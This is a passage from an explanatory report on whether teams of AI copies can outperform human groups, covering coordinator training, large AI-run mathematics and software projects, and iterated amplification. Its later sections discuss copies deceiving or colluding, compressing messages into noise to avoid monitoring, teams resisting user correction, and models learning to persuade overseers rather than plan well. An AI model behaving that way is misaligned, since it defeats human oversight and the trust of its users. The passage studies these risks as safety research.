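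Coordinators got better results when Gao and colleagues gave them written lessons from earlier runs, including notes on what each helper model was good at. A coordinator of identical copies would need fewer notes on how the helpers differ, but it could still learn from the other lessons.

None of these experiments put a person in charge of the same helpers. They compare models only with each other, while the fourth premise compares a model with a human coordinator. GPT-5.4 also never attempted the tasks alone, so its lead doesn't show that it got more done with helpers than it would have without them.

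### How developers train a coordinator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives an unusually full public account of training a model to coordinate. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices that earned higher rewards more likely. It works roughly like this:

1. Moonshot's engineers take an earlier version of the model and freeze it, which means that its weights no longer change. Copies of this version serve as helpers.
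2. The coordinator receives a task that one agent could hardly finish within the permitted number of steps, such as searching many independent sources or downloading a large set of files. Its instructions do not tell it to use helpers.
3. The coordinator either works on the task itself or creates helpers and gives each one a part. Their reports reach it in the same way as the results of a web search.
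4. At the end, the whole run receives a reward.
5. Training changes the coordinator's weights and leaves the helpers as they were.

Once training begins, the coordinator and its helpers no longer have the same weights. To save computation, Moonshot started with small helpers and later moved to larger ones.

#### What earns a reward

The reward for a run has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

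The first term rewards the coordinator for creating helpers. Without it, the coordinator tends to do everything itself, because it is not yet good at delegating and its early attempts rarely help. But a coordinator can earn this reward by launching many helpers with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards the share of helpers that complete their parts. The last term, r_perf, scores the final result.

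If each term lies between 0 and 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ both start at 0.2, a coordinator earns 1 for solving the task alone, 1.4 for solving it with helpers who all finish, and 0.2 for launching idle helpers and failing. At this stage, delegating raises the reward even when it doesn't help solve the task. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. Solving the task then earns 1 with or without helpers, so using them raises the expected reward only when it makes success more likely. This also removes the incentive to hand out trivial parts that helpers are sure to complete, a behaviour that Gandhi and colleagues' bonus for successful helpers had produced.

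Moonshot limits the time a run may take by counting critical steps. For each stage of the work, this is the number of steps the coordinator takes plus the number taken by its slowest helper:

critical steps = Σ (coordinator's steps + steps of the slowest helper)

If the coordinator takes one step to launch three helpers in parallel, and they need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 steps. Adding ten more helpers for the easy parts doesn't change that count, but splitting the longest part into two halves of 20 steps reduces it to 21. The coordinator therefore learns to find the part that delays the stage. Because the measure ignores total computation, it trains the coordinator to finish quickly but not to use less computation.

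#### Who deserves the credit

When a hundred helpers work on a task, it is hard to tell which of their choices made it succeed or fail. The answer may be right even if several helpers made mistakes, or wrong even if nearly all of them did well. Ngo thought this difficulty, called the credit assignment problem, might make it hard to train copies of a system for teamwork if the system was trained alone. He gave the example of a member that starts to learn a useful new skill but gets in the others' way at first. This lowers the group's reward, so the member learns to stop trying.

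The simplest solution is to give every decision in a run the same credit,

A = R − R̄

where R is the reward for this run and R̄ is the average for similar runs. If such runs succeed 60 per cent of the time, every decision in a successful one receives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. In a run of 1,500 steps, a brilliant division of the task gets exactly as much credit as a pointless web search. Over many runs the difference should average out, but the longer the runs are, the harder it becomes to detect. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of 84 works on the subject and related ones, names this as a main obstacle to training large teams.

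Moonshot avoids much of the difficulty by freezing the helpers, so that only the coordinator's decisions need credit. In one of the company's tests, the coordinator could take up to 15 steps and each helper up to 100. If training runs were similar, the credit for a success was spread over about 15 decisions instead of more than a thousand. But frozen helpers can't learn to work better in a team, for example by asking about an unclear instruction or warning the coordinator of a problem that affects another part of the work.

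Other methods train the helpers too and try to measure what each one contributed. One compares the team's result with and without a given member, averaged over the different teams that member could have joined. A finer method estimates how the result would have changed if a particular message had been different. Only one work in Zhang's collection explicitly estimates credit for single messages this way. Zhang found no method that specifically trains a coordinator to decide when to stop, which Anthropic's early lead agents did badly.

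#### What training gained

On searches that require a long list of items, Kimi K2.5 scored 79.0 per cent with helpers and 72.8 per cent as a single agent on F1, a measure that is high only if the list is both accurate and complete. The team was also up to 4.5 times as fast, and the time saved grew with the difficulty of the target, according to Moonshot's launch announcement. For the next version, K2.6, NVIDIA lists 86.3 per cent with helpers and 83.2 per cent without on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, so the helpers removed a little under a fifth of the failures. In these results, the gain in speed is much more impressive than the gain in accuracy.

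The comparisons set a trained team against a single agent, so the measured gain includes any benefit an untrained coordinator would have had from using helpers. *Kimi K2.5* does report that accuracy rose steadily during training while the coordinator used more helpers in parallel, which suggests that the coordinator was learning something useful.

It is less certain how far that learning carries over. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, Kimi K2.5 came ninth out of ten coordinators, with an average of 32.8. It was second best at two tasks that depend on choosing the right helper for each part. But it scored well below GPT-5.4 on two other tasks that closely resemble the ones it had trained on, with 12.1 against 38.7 on wide web searches and 36.5 against 87.8 on downloading batches of files.

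The most likely reason is that Gao and colleagues used different software and helpers. Zhang warns that a model trained with one set of tools and instructions may behave differently with another. Kimi K2.5 may have learned more about managing its own frozen helpers in Moonshot's system than about managing in general. OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-5.4, so that model may also have been trained to coordinate. The public evidence suggests that general ability accounts for a large part of a model's skill at coordination, but that a developer still has to add instructions or training that fit the particular team. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a superhuman system whose developer has done that work, but a guess for one that has only been shown to perform well alone.

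The published training methods also work at a far smaller scale than the teams in the substitution argument would require. Zhang puts most academic experiments at 10 to 100 steps per run. Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 helpers over 1,500 steps, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm* reports a limit of 300 helpers and 4,000 steps for a later version. All of these helpers work for one coordinator. In a team of ten thousand, some copies would have to coordinate other coordinators. Moonshot's method treats every copy below the top coordinator as part of the environment, so it would not train these intermediate coordinators.

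## AI teams compared with human groups

Published training methods cover only fairly small teams, but developers have run much larger ones. In August and September 2026, teams ranging from dozens of copies to about ten thousand worked on problems that mathematicians had studied for years. These projects are the closest thing so far to a test of the substitution argument, though nobody designed them for that purpose.

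### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison between a team of AI copies and a human department is fair only if both do the same job. If the copies take a week to write a program that would have taken the department a year, but nobody can maintain it, they have made a different product from one that a company can build on for ten years. The people must also work as a group, with someone coordinating them and a reason to hurry, rather than as several experts working separately. The time they take should be measured, not estimated by a manager.

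Evaluators also need to know each side's time, cost, tools and outside help, including what it spent on failed attempts. Ngo's (*t*,*n*) scale fixes the number of people and their time but not the AI's budget, so an AI team could meet his standard and still cost more than the group it beat. Outside help is easy to overlook. A person who picks the problem, lists the intermediate steps or passes on a promising idea has done part of the coordinator's work. The side that goes second can also read what the first side learned.

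None of the large AI projects described here fully meets this standard. In some, though, the AI team was so much faster that correcting for the differences would probably not change who won.

### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians write proofs for one another and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, in a language that a computer can check. In Lean, a widely used language of this kind, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026). Just as a function that expects a number rejects text in ordinary programming, Lean rejects anything that isn't a complete proof of the statement. An author can, however, write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean lets the work continue but records the gap.

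This kind of checking helps large teams because it stops small errors from compounding as they did in the chain of shuffles. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic published in September 2026 contains 29,511 theorems, so an error rate of one in a thousand would have left about thirty wrong. Because Lean rejects wrong proofs, a coordinator can accept work from a thousand copies without reading it.

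However, Lean checks the statement somebody typed, which may not be the one they meant. If a definition accidentally describes something that can't exist, every theorem about it is true but useless. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 per cent of proved statements matched the intended mathematics. Lean can also have bugs. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits used one to make Lean accept a very short fake proof. Running a second, independently written checker reduces this risk, because a fake proof would have to pass both.

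### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which Wiles spent a year repairing, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. The published proof is 129 pages long and draws on much earlier mathematics, most of which nobody had yet written in Lean.

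Anthropic's first attempts to have copies of Claude formalise it failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after the company moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng developed with his group at Columbia University.

#### How Prove2Me divides the work

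Chen and colleagues explain why it works badly to have many agents fill in the gaps in a formal proof within one set of files. When one agent changes a lemma, the computer has to recompile everything that depends on it, and agents editing the same files get in each other's way. Other large projects send every change through a single queue, which becomes the bottleneck.

Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proofs, and nobody can change a statement after publication. An agent that can't prove a theorem outright can submit a "proof sketch", which derives it from other statements that may not have proofs yet. Chen and colleagues give the example of a theorem about *n*-dimensional cubes, which says that any set of more than half the corners includes a corner with at least √*n* neighbours in the set. The sketch derives the theorem from several lemmas about matrices, and Lean confirms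 that the lemmas together imply it. Any lemma without a proof becomes a task for another agent. An agent can also show that a statement is false by proving its negation.

This removes much of the handover problem that the lidar designer raised. A Lean statement and its definitions specify exactly what the next agent has to prove, even if they contain no hint of how. Agents can therefore combine their results without a shared understanding of the whole proof, though somebody still has to find useful lemmas.

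#### Eleven days in August

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the successful run lasted from early on 7 August 2026 until 10 p.m. on 17 August. Dozens of agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. People wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally set priorities, as when Peng asked the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

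The agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma. Another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about. That evening an agent objected to a different lemma, and the agent that had approved it found two mistakes in its own argument and retracted it.

Copies of one model can therefore catch each other's mistakes, at least when a calculation can settle the question. Seymour Cash and Claudius had the same blind spots about onion futures and no such calculation to do. But Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they don't show how often every reviewer missed the same error. An error that got past the reviewers would have wasted time, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of it.

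The agents were much worse at predicting their own speed. On the fifth morning, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. They expected another step to take weeks, but one agent completed it in two hours and sixteen minutes. A coordinator that relied on these estimates could easily assign far too many helpers to a job or abandon a promising route.

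Prove2Me had checked each proof only against the statements it relied on, so the team recompiled everything as one project and ran two outside checking tools. One confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement, and the other, an independently written version of Lean's core checker, accepted the whole proof.

The finished proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. Much of this is duplication. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Moving to a newer version of Lean required changes to about a quarter of the 29,511 main proof files. So the platform avoided some coordination by letting agents repeat work, which worked well for finishing quickly but left the proof hard to maintain.

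#### A thousand agents in November

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a second run, which used an early version of that model and general-purpose tools instead of Prove2Me. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a database, and submitted their proofs to a common file store.

| | August run | Run published in November |
|---|---|---|
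| Team | Dozens of agents | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | A little under 2 million lines |
| Project-specific material | The goal, plus 106 files adapted from human projects | The goal, 59 intermediate statements, their definitions and 47 proved lemmas |
| Human steering | Occasional priorities | None during the run |

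The second team was about nine times as fast, but it started with much more, including the 59 intermediate statements, which amounted to a plan of the proof, and the 47 lemmas from the August run. The lead still had to split the work further and assign it, and the helpers had to find the remaining steps. The result is good evidence that a thousand copies can carry out a difficult plan without a person managing them, but weaker evidence that they could have produced the plan.

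It also doesn't show what the extra agents contributed, because the model, tools and starting material changed too. Hardware also limited team size. When the agents shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out, so Martin and colleagues had to give each of the thousand agents its own virtual machine.

Output tokens give a rough idea of the cost. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* lists Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens. Both runs used other models, but at that price the August run's output would cost about $300,000 and the later run's about $100,000. These figures exclude the text the agents read, the failed attempts and the researchers' time.

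#### The human project

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads the main human effort to formalise the theorem. The project is funded from October 2024 to September 2029. Its goal for that period is to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s, which it assumes for now. Buzzard never aimed to finish a complete proof in that time. The project follows a more modern proof than the AI team did, and its members write general, readable mathematics that others can reuse.

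In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard says that he and several others spent most of 2025 formalising a result that mathematicians had known since the 1960s. His proof did not strictly need this work, and a group racing Anthropic would have spent the year differently, but he wanted some of the result's main ingredients in Mathlib.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment is a better guide to how fast people can work towards one fixed target. According to Chen and colleagues, a community of volunteers and specialists needed about eighteen months to formalise a modern theorem by Peter Scholze. That is about fifty times as long as eleven days, though the comparison is rough because the theorems were different.

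I doubt any human group would have produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, even with the same preparation. But this does not make the AI team better than Buzzard's group at building a library. Its versions of the major theorems cover only the cases this proof needs, and Claude itself judged that the files would fail most of Mathlib's mechanical entry rules. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

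### The Navier–Stokes problem

The agents in both Fermat runs had a published proof to follow, whereas OpenAI's team solved an open problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how copies of an unreleased model proved that smooth fluid flows can break down. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They started groups of agents on all the open ones and on some easier questions. Two of the four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem require a proof that flows stay smooth, and the other two require a proof that they can break down. The researchers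 gave opposing versions to separate groups so that they did not have to guess the answer.

One of the easier questions concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours showed that such a fluid can develop a singularity without any outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

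Agents could communicate within their group, and the researchers encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and write them into new instructions. The group that found the proof had received such instructions. Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared the process to a bumblebee carrying information between groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

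Keeping groups apart at first is a sensible response to the worry that copies will all pursue the same idea, because each group can develop an unpopular approach before hearing that the others prefer something else. But people decided when to share findings, which problem should get more agents and when to change the model, whereas in the substitution argument a copy makes those decisions.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The proof covers the case where a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest.

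The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens. If 10,000 agents had run for the whole 88 hours, each would have sent about three messages an hour. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million possible pairs, so most pairs can never have exchanged a direct message. The team therefore avoided most of the pairwise communication behind Brooks's law, though OpenAI does not say how the agents organised themselves.

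#### The cost and the human comparison

OpenAI's executives said that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the attempted problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. About $6.5 million of that would be for Navier–Stokes. The internal model may cost more or less to run than GPT-6 Astra.

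Mathematicians had worked on the question for about 90 years without solving it. The agents had a stored copy of the internet, so they could use everything those mathematicians had published. A group of people starting on the same day could have used it too. Nobody assembled such a group and gave it millions of dollars to spend, but it is hard to believe that one would have finished in 88 hours.

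Work on the Euler equations allows a closer comparison. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent about a year on a method that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed, Scientific American reports. In August 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's agents settled the version without a force.

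Two people working full time for a year put in about 4,000 hours, while 100 agents running for 50 hours put in 5,000. By this crude measure the two teams did similar amounts of work, and the agents had the advantage of doing it in two days. But the teams worked on different problems, and the mathematicians may not have worked on theirs full time. The mathematicians also used Anthropic's language models, so they were not a human group working without AI.

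#### The dispute over credit

*Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises Buckmaster's public statement, in which he alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. Buckmaster questioned whether the pair's private Codex sessions had informed OpenAI's work, but said he didn't know whether anyone had used their data. He also reported demands to remove Alpöge from the author list.

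OpenAI denies using the pair's work. It says that its researchers and agents saw none of it before publication, and that the two sides' proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges that the rumour that prompted its effort was related to the pair, and that they were first to solve the Euler problem with a force. OpenAI considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

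The dispute also affects the comparison, because if the agents had learned about the method from the pair's unpublished work, humans would deserve part of the credit for the result. Even on OpenAI's account, the researchers had heard the rumour, which suggested that such problems had become solvable. That is a small hint compared with a proof, but it influenced the decision to spend millions of dollars.

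### Software projects and research decisions

Software companies have more often used AI to replace part of a human team's work, though they rarely run a human team alongside it for comparison. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervised copies of Claude, which converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days.

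According to TinyFish, a run could use up to 1,000 helpers, with sixteen working at a time. Two reviewing agents checked each file, and other agents kept making repairs until the program compiled and passed its tests, which people had written before the project began. The old program also specified what almost every part of the new one should do, and the coordinator could divide the work by its files. A team designing a new product would not start with existing tests, a detailed specification or a ready-made way to divide the work.

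GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent was less automatic. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that the project produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer drove most of the work, with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 made a change throughout the payments company Stripe's 50 million lines of code in a day, and that a team would have needed an estimated two months or more to do it by hand.

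Copies can also write a large program from scratch. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in fees, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. That is cheap compared with a professional team, but established compilers do much more than this one had to do to pass Carlini's test.

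Larger teams of coding agents can be very wasteful. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes experiments at the software company Cursor with hundreds of agents on one project. The agents wrote over a million lines but used trillions of tokens, and Lin found it hard to work out how to coordinate them. The August Fermat run produced 13 million lines from about 6 billion output tokens. The two token counts may not cover the same kinds of token, but the gap is so large that the number of lines is clearly a poor measure of how efficiently a team works.

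Research also depends on choosing which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model or person designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task.

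The best of several people is a stronger baseline than a typical expert, but it is still one person's attempt. A coordinated group could have shared failed experiments, avoided repeating them and argued over what the results meant, though it could also have spent too much time coordinating. *TasteVal* therefore supports the first premise of the substitution argument, that the system does each member's work better, and does so in an area where checking is harder than in mathematics. It did not test a team of copies or a team of people.

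### What the successes depended on

Using many copies mainly saved time in the Fermat runs. A single copy writing 100 tokens a second without a break would need almost two years to produce the 6 billion tokens of the August run, and about 41 years to produce the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes effort. It might waste less work, but it would have to keep track of the project for that long.

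Teams much smaller than a thousand agents can formalise serious mathematics. Anthropic's researchers took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes, using three personal subscriptions. Chen and colleagues cite a single coding agent that wrote about 130,000 lines of Lean on topology. So a thousand agents may be needed to finish within 29 hours, but not to do the mathematics itself.

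In the Navier–Stokes case, the new model probably mattered more than the number of agents. Nearly 100 agents were enough for the Euler problem, and developers had been running teams of that size for months, so somebody could have solved it earlier if numbers had been the main obstacle. The full Navier–Stokes problem may still have required thousands of copies. OpenAI has not reported giving an older model the same team structure and budget, which would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the number of agents.

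Anthropic's agents also began to succeed when it moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that organised their work better, although their model was already capable enough. The later team succeeded without the platform, but it had a newer model and a list of intermediate statements, either of which might have compensated for not having it. These results support the earlier evidence that copies of a strong model work well together only when they are suitably organised.

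Automatic checking helped most with combining work in the Fermat runs, where agents could safely use each other's accepted proofs. It played a smaller role in the Navier–Stokes search because the Lean proof came after the 88 hours. The agents could run code during the search, but they must have relied heavily on their own judgment about which ideas were worth developing. This makes the search the more impressive example of cooperation between copies, even though outsiders needed a formal check to gain confidence in the result quickly.

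People had prepared some of these projects far more than others. They had supplied a complete proof to translate for Fermat, and a working program and its tests for Bun. For Navier–Stokes, they supplied the published mathematics and steered the search, but nobody had a proof. The case for a team of copies beating human groups is therefore strongest in mathematics, where even an open problem has a precise statement and a proof can settle it.

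Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes the Japanese company Rakuten, whose agents close issues about ten times as fast as before. Rakuten keeps taking on more tasks, and its progress increasingly depends on people to judge the results. "Adding more agents doesn't add judgment," Anthropic writes. Anthropic sells the agents, and its account includes no measurements of a human group, but it does show that copies had not yet taken over the work of judging results.

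## Whether good behaviour survives copying and amplification

A team of copies can finish a job faster than people could and still do it in a way nobody wanted. Christiano designed iterated amplification mainly to prevent this. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes a choice between two kinds of training. A developer can reward a model for the results of its actions, which lets it discover methods that no person knows. But the reward only approximates what people want, and a model that pursues it very effectively may do great harm. The developer can instead train the model to imitate a person, which is safer but limits the model to what people can already do. Amplification would avoid this choice because each new model imitates a team that people already have reason to trust, and the team becomes more capable every round.

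### The argument as an induction

Here, "aligned" means only that an AI is trying to do what its user wants. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) gives the example of an AI that tries to paint a wall in the colour its user wants, which is aligned even if it guesses the wrong colour. In comments on that guide, Christiano adds that the method should prevent intentional catastrophes but not catastrophic mistakes.

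With X(n) again standing for the model after n rounds, the argument goes as follows:

1. Base case: X(1), which imitates the person H, is aligned.
2. Amplification step: if X(n) is aligned, then so is the team of H and several copies of X(n).
3. Distillation step: if the team is aligned, then so is X(n+1), which learns to give the team's answers.

Therefore every later model is aligned, however capable it becomes.

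An inductive argument works only if every step holds. If each round had an independent 99 per cent chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through 25 rounds would be only 78 per cent.

Even the base case is doubtful. It requires H to be trustworthy and X(1) to copy whatever makes H trustworthy. Even a careful person occasionally behaves badly for no clear reason, and some messages might reliably mislead them. X(1) would inherit both weaknesses, and Christiano proposed a separate remedy for each.

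### Rare failures

Suppose each copy behaves badly one time in a hundred, at random. A coordinator that relies on ten copies then gets at least one bad contribution almost 10 per cent of the time. If one bad contribution is enough to spoil the answer, the team fails almost ten times as often as a single copy.

Christiano calls the remedy reliability amplification. Three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, exactly one of the three is bad about 3 per cent of the time. If the two good copies always recognise the bad proposal, the team fails only when at least two copies are bad, which happens about 0.03 per cent of the time. If they can't tell the proposals apart, the team picks the bad one in a third of the cases where one copy is bad, and its failure rate stays at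 about 1 per cent.

The vote has to gain more reliability than the next round of amplification loses. If ten helpers multiply a small failure rate ε by ten, and the vote turns a rate ε into roughly 3ε², then one round of both gives

3 × (10ε)² = 300ε²

This is lower than ε only if ε is below 1/300, or a third of a per cent. A rate of 0.1 per cent would fall to 0.03 per cent, but a rate of 1 per cent would rise to about 3 per cent.

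The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but measurements of correlated errors make this doubtful. It also assumes that a bad copy is not much cleverer than the good ones, since otherwise it could win the discussion.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025) presents a related method that compares the probabilities different models assign to an answer. With two models, it limits the chance of an unsafe output to some multiple of the safer model's chance, and it may give no answer if their probabilities overlap too little. The method needs models that differ, because two copies with the same weights and the same input assign identical probabilities, so neither is safer.

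### Inputs that mislead every copy

Voting can't help against a message that misleads all the voters. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a clever argument that would persuade him to sabotage a project. If ten copies of him saw the argument, it would persuade all ten.

Security amplification tries to make such attacks harder to find by ensuring that no copy ever considers the whole message. Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as

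k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that a particular random way of generating questions produces Q. Suppose the simplest question that corrupts a single copy has complexity k*. If the team can break every question at least that complex into pieces simpler than k*, no copy sees anything dangerous. An attack on the team must then be more complex than an attack on one member. A team made of such teams should be harder still to attack.

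A subquestion is simpler than the original question if many different questions could have led to it. For example, "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. Christiano estimates that if every question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original.

The simplest pieces also have to be safe, and developers could partly test this. Christiano felt fairly comfortable assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful person. He did not feel safe assuming this for 10³⁰ questions, and was unsure about numbers in between. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would need about 50 years to write 100 million, but software could generate them much faster.

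This protection makes the team less capable. If no copy may read a whole French sentence, the team translates worse than one of its members would alone. After enough rounds it may know no French at all and have to use a dictionary. Christiano was willing to accept this if the team could still learn what it needed from outside sources. But it is a serious problem for the substitution argument, because the safer team may no longer beat the human group. Christiano later added that the splitting procedure he had in mind can't work by itself, though he still found the general approach plausible.

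### Harm that a helper can't see

Splitting a task into small pieces also keeps from each copy information it needs to behave well. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* gives the example of an AI that has to drive someone to a meeting. Whether it may run over a pigeon on the way depends on whether the bird is common or the last male passenger pigeon. A copy that knows only its own part of the task can't judge that, and giving every copy the full context defeats the purpose of splitting the task.

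*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jones and colleagues in which adversaries combined models that were each safe and used them to accomplish harmful tasks that neither model could reliably do alone.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* also objects to the form of the induction, because an AI is aligned only for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter, for example, is harmless as long as it can't control who sends or receives messages. Careful training might make X(n+1) as safe as X(n) on the old tasks. But each new round is meant to give the model harder tasks and more options, and safety on the old tasks doesn't guarantee that it will be safe with these.

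Christiano's supporters reply that the copies only need to be corrigible, not to know everything people value. Corrigible copies are honest, volunteer useful information and keep the user in control. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* argues that corrigibility might be easier to achieve because an AI needn't understand people very well to predict that they would object if it lied to them or killed them. A mostly corrigible AI would also help people correct its remaining faults, so small errors might shrink from round to round instead of growing.

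However, corrigibility has no precise definition, and a reader who explained this reply conceded that its apparent ease might be an illusion. According to *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered prizes for criticisms of his approach and gave Wei Dai $5,000 for points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces.

A group can also fail to be corrigible even if every member is. Suppose one copy works out what the user values, and another works out which action best serves those values. Each task is harmless by itself, but if the team carries out the result, it is pursuing a fixed goal and may not let the user change it. Christiano concluded that the person in charge would have to understand which kinds of optimisation cause this and avoid them, and that good sense would not be enough.

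Yudkowsky objected to the scheme as a whole. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he wrote that Christiano's answers to some difficulties seemed to make others worse, and that he could see no consistent version in which everything worked at once. For example, small pieces protect copies from persuasive attacks but hide the context, and making the pieces large enough to restore the context exposes the copies to those attacks again.

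### Aims that the team never had

Suppose H asks many copies for a plan and stops at the first one that looks good. The next model learns to produce plans that H quickly accepts, and after a few rounds the copies may be better at persuading H than at planning. Even if the copies don't conspire, a shared bias will make their summaries lean the same way, and H may have no other source of information. Even true summaries could mislead H. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the way an AI frames accurate evidence can affect how a person interprets it.

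How serious this is depends on the training method. One reader of *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* argued that a model trained to imitate the team is safe, because it behaves roughly as a large group of people would, but thought that a model trained to maximise a score from the team is unsafe. Christiano nevertheless preferred a scoring method, in which the model maximises the approval of an overseer made up of a person and AI helpers. The 2018 experiments had also led him and his colleagues to expect that many important applications would need rewards, so developers may not be able to use the version with the strongest safety argument.

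A model trained to imitate the team may match it on every training question but behave differently on new ones. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven safety methods against seven ways they could fail. Their table lists only two weaknesses for iterated amplification, its high cost and the risk that models generalise badly from training. But they write in the text that copies working on different subtasks may also deceive people or collude, which would make four. They also assume that the method needs no earlier training on large amounts of text, although nearly all current models begin that way.

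### One large system or many copies?

Developers may run large teams of AIs whether or not iterated amplification works. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo asked how safe such a team would be compared with a single AI that could do the same intellectual work.

The team might be easier to understand, because its members have to exchange messages in a common language that people could read. Developers could also limit how much the copies send, though one reader replied that under such a limit the copies would compress their messages into what looked like noise. The team's organisation is also easier to change, but the copies could change it themselves.

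A single system is probably easier to give a new goal than a team, because retraining it avoids the credit assignment problem. Ngo expected a team to pursue goals less single-mindedly, since its members might want different things, though competition between them could also push the group towards dangerous behaviour. Copies of one model start with the same aims, so they would get little protection from differing goals.

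Ngo concluded that how the individual members are trained matters most. He thought it was much less clear which design would be safer if both used the same kind of training.

### When nobody is responsible for safety

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether a team of copies of one model behaves as well as a single copy. Their team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same version of Claude. The manager split a programming job into eight parts, one for each programmer. In the basic version, the programmers could not message one another.

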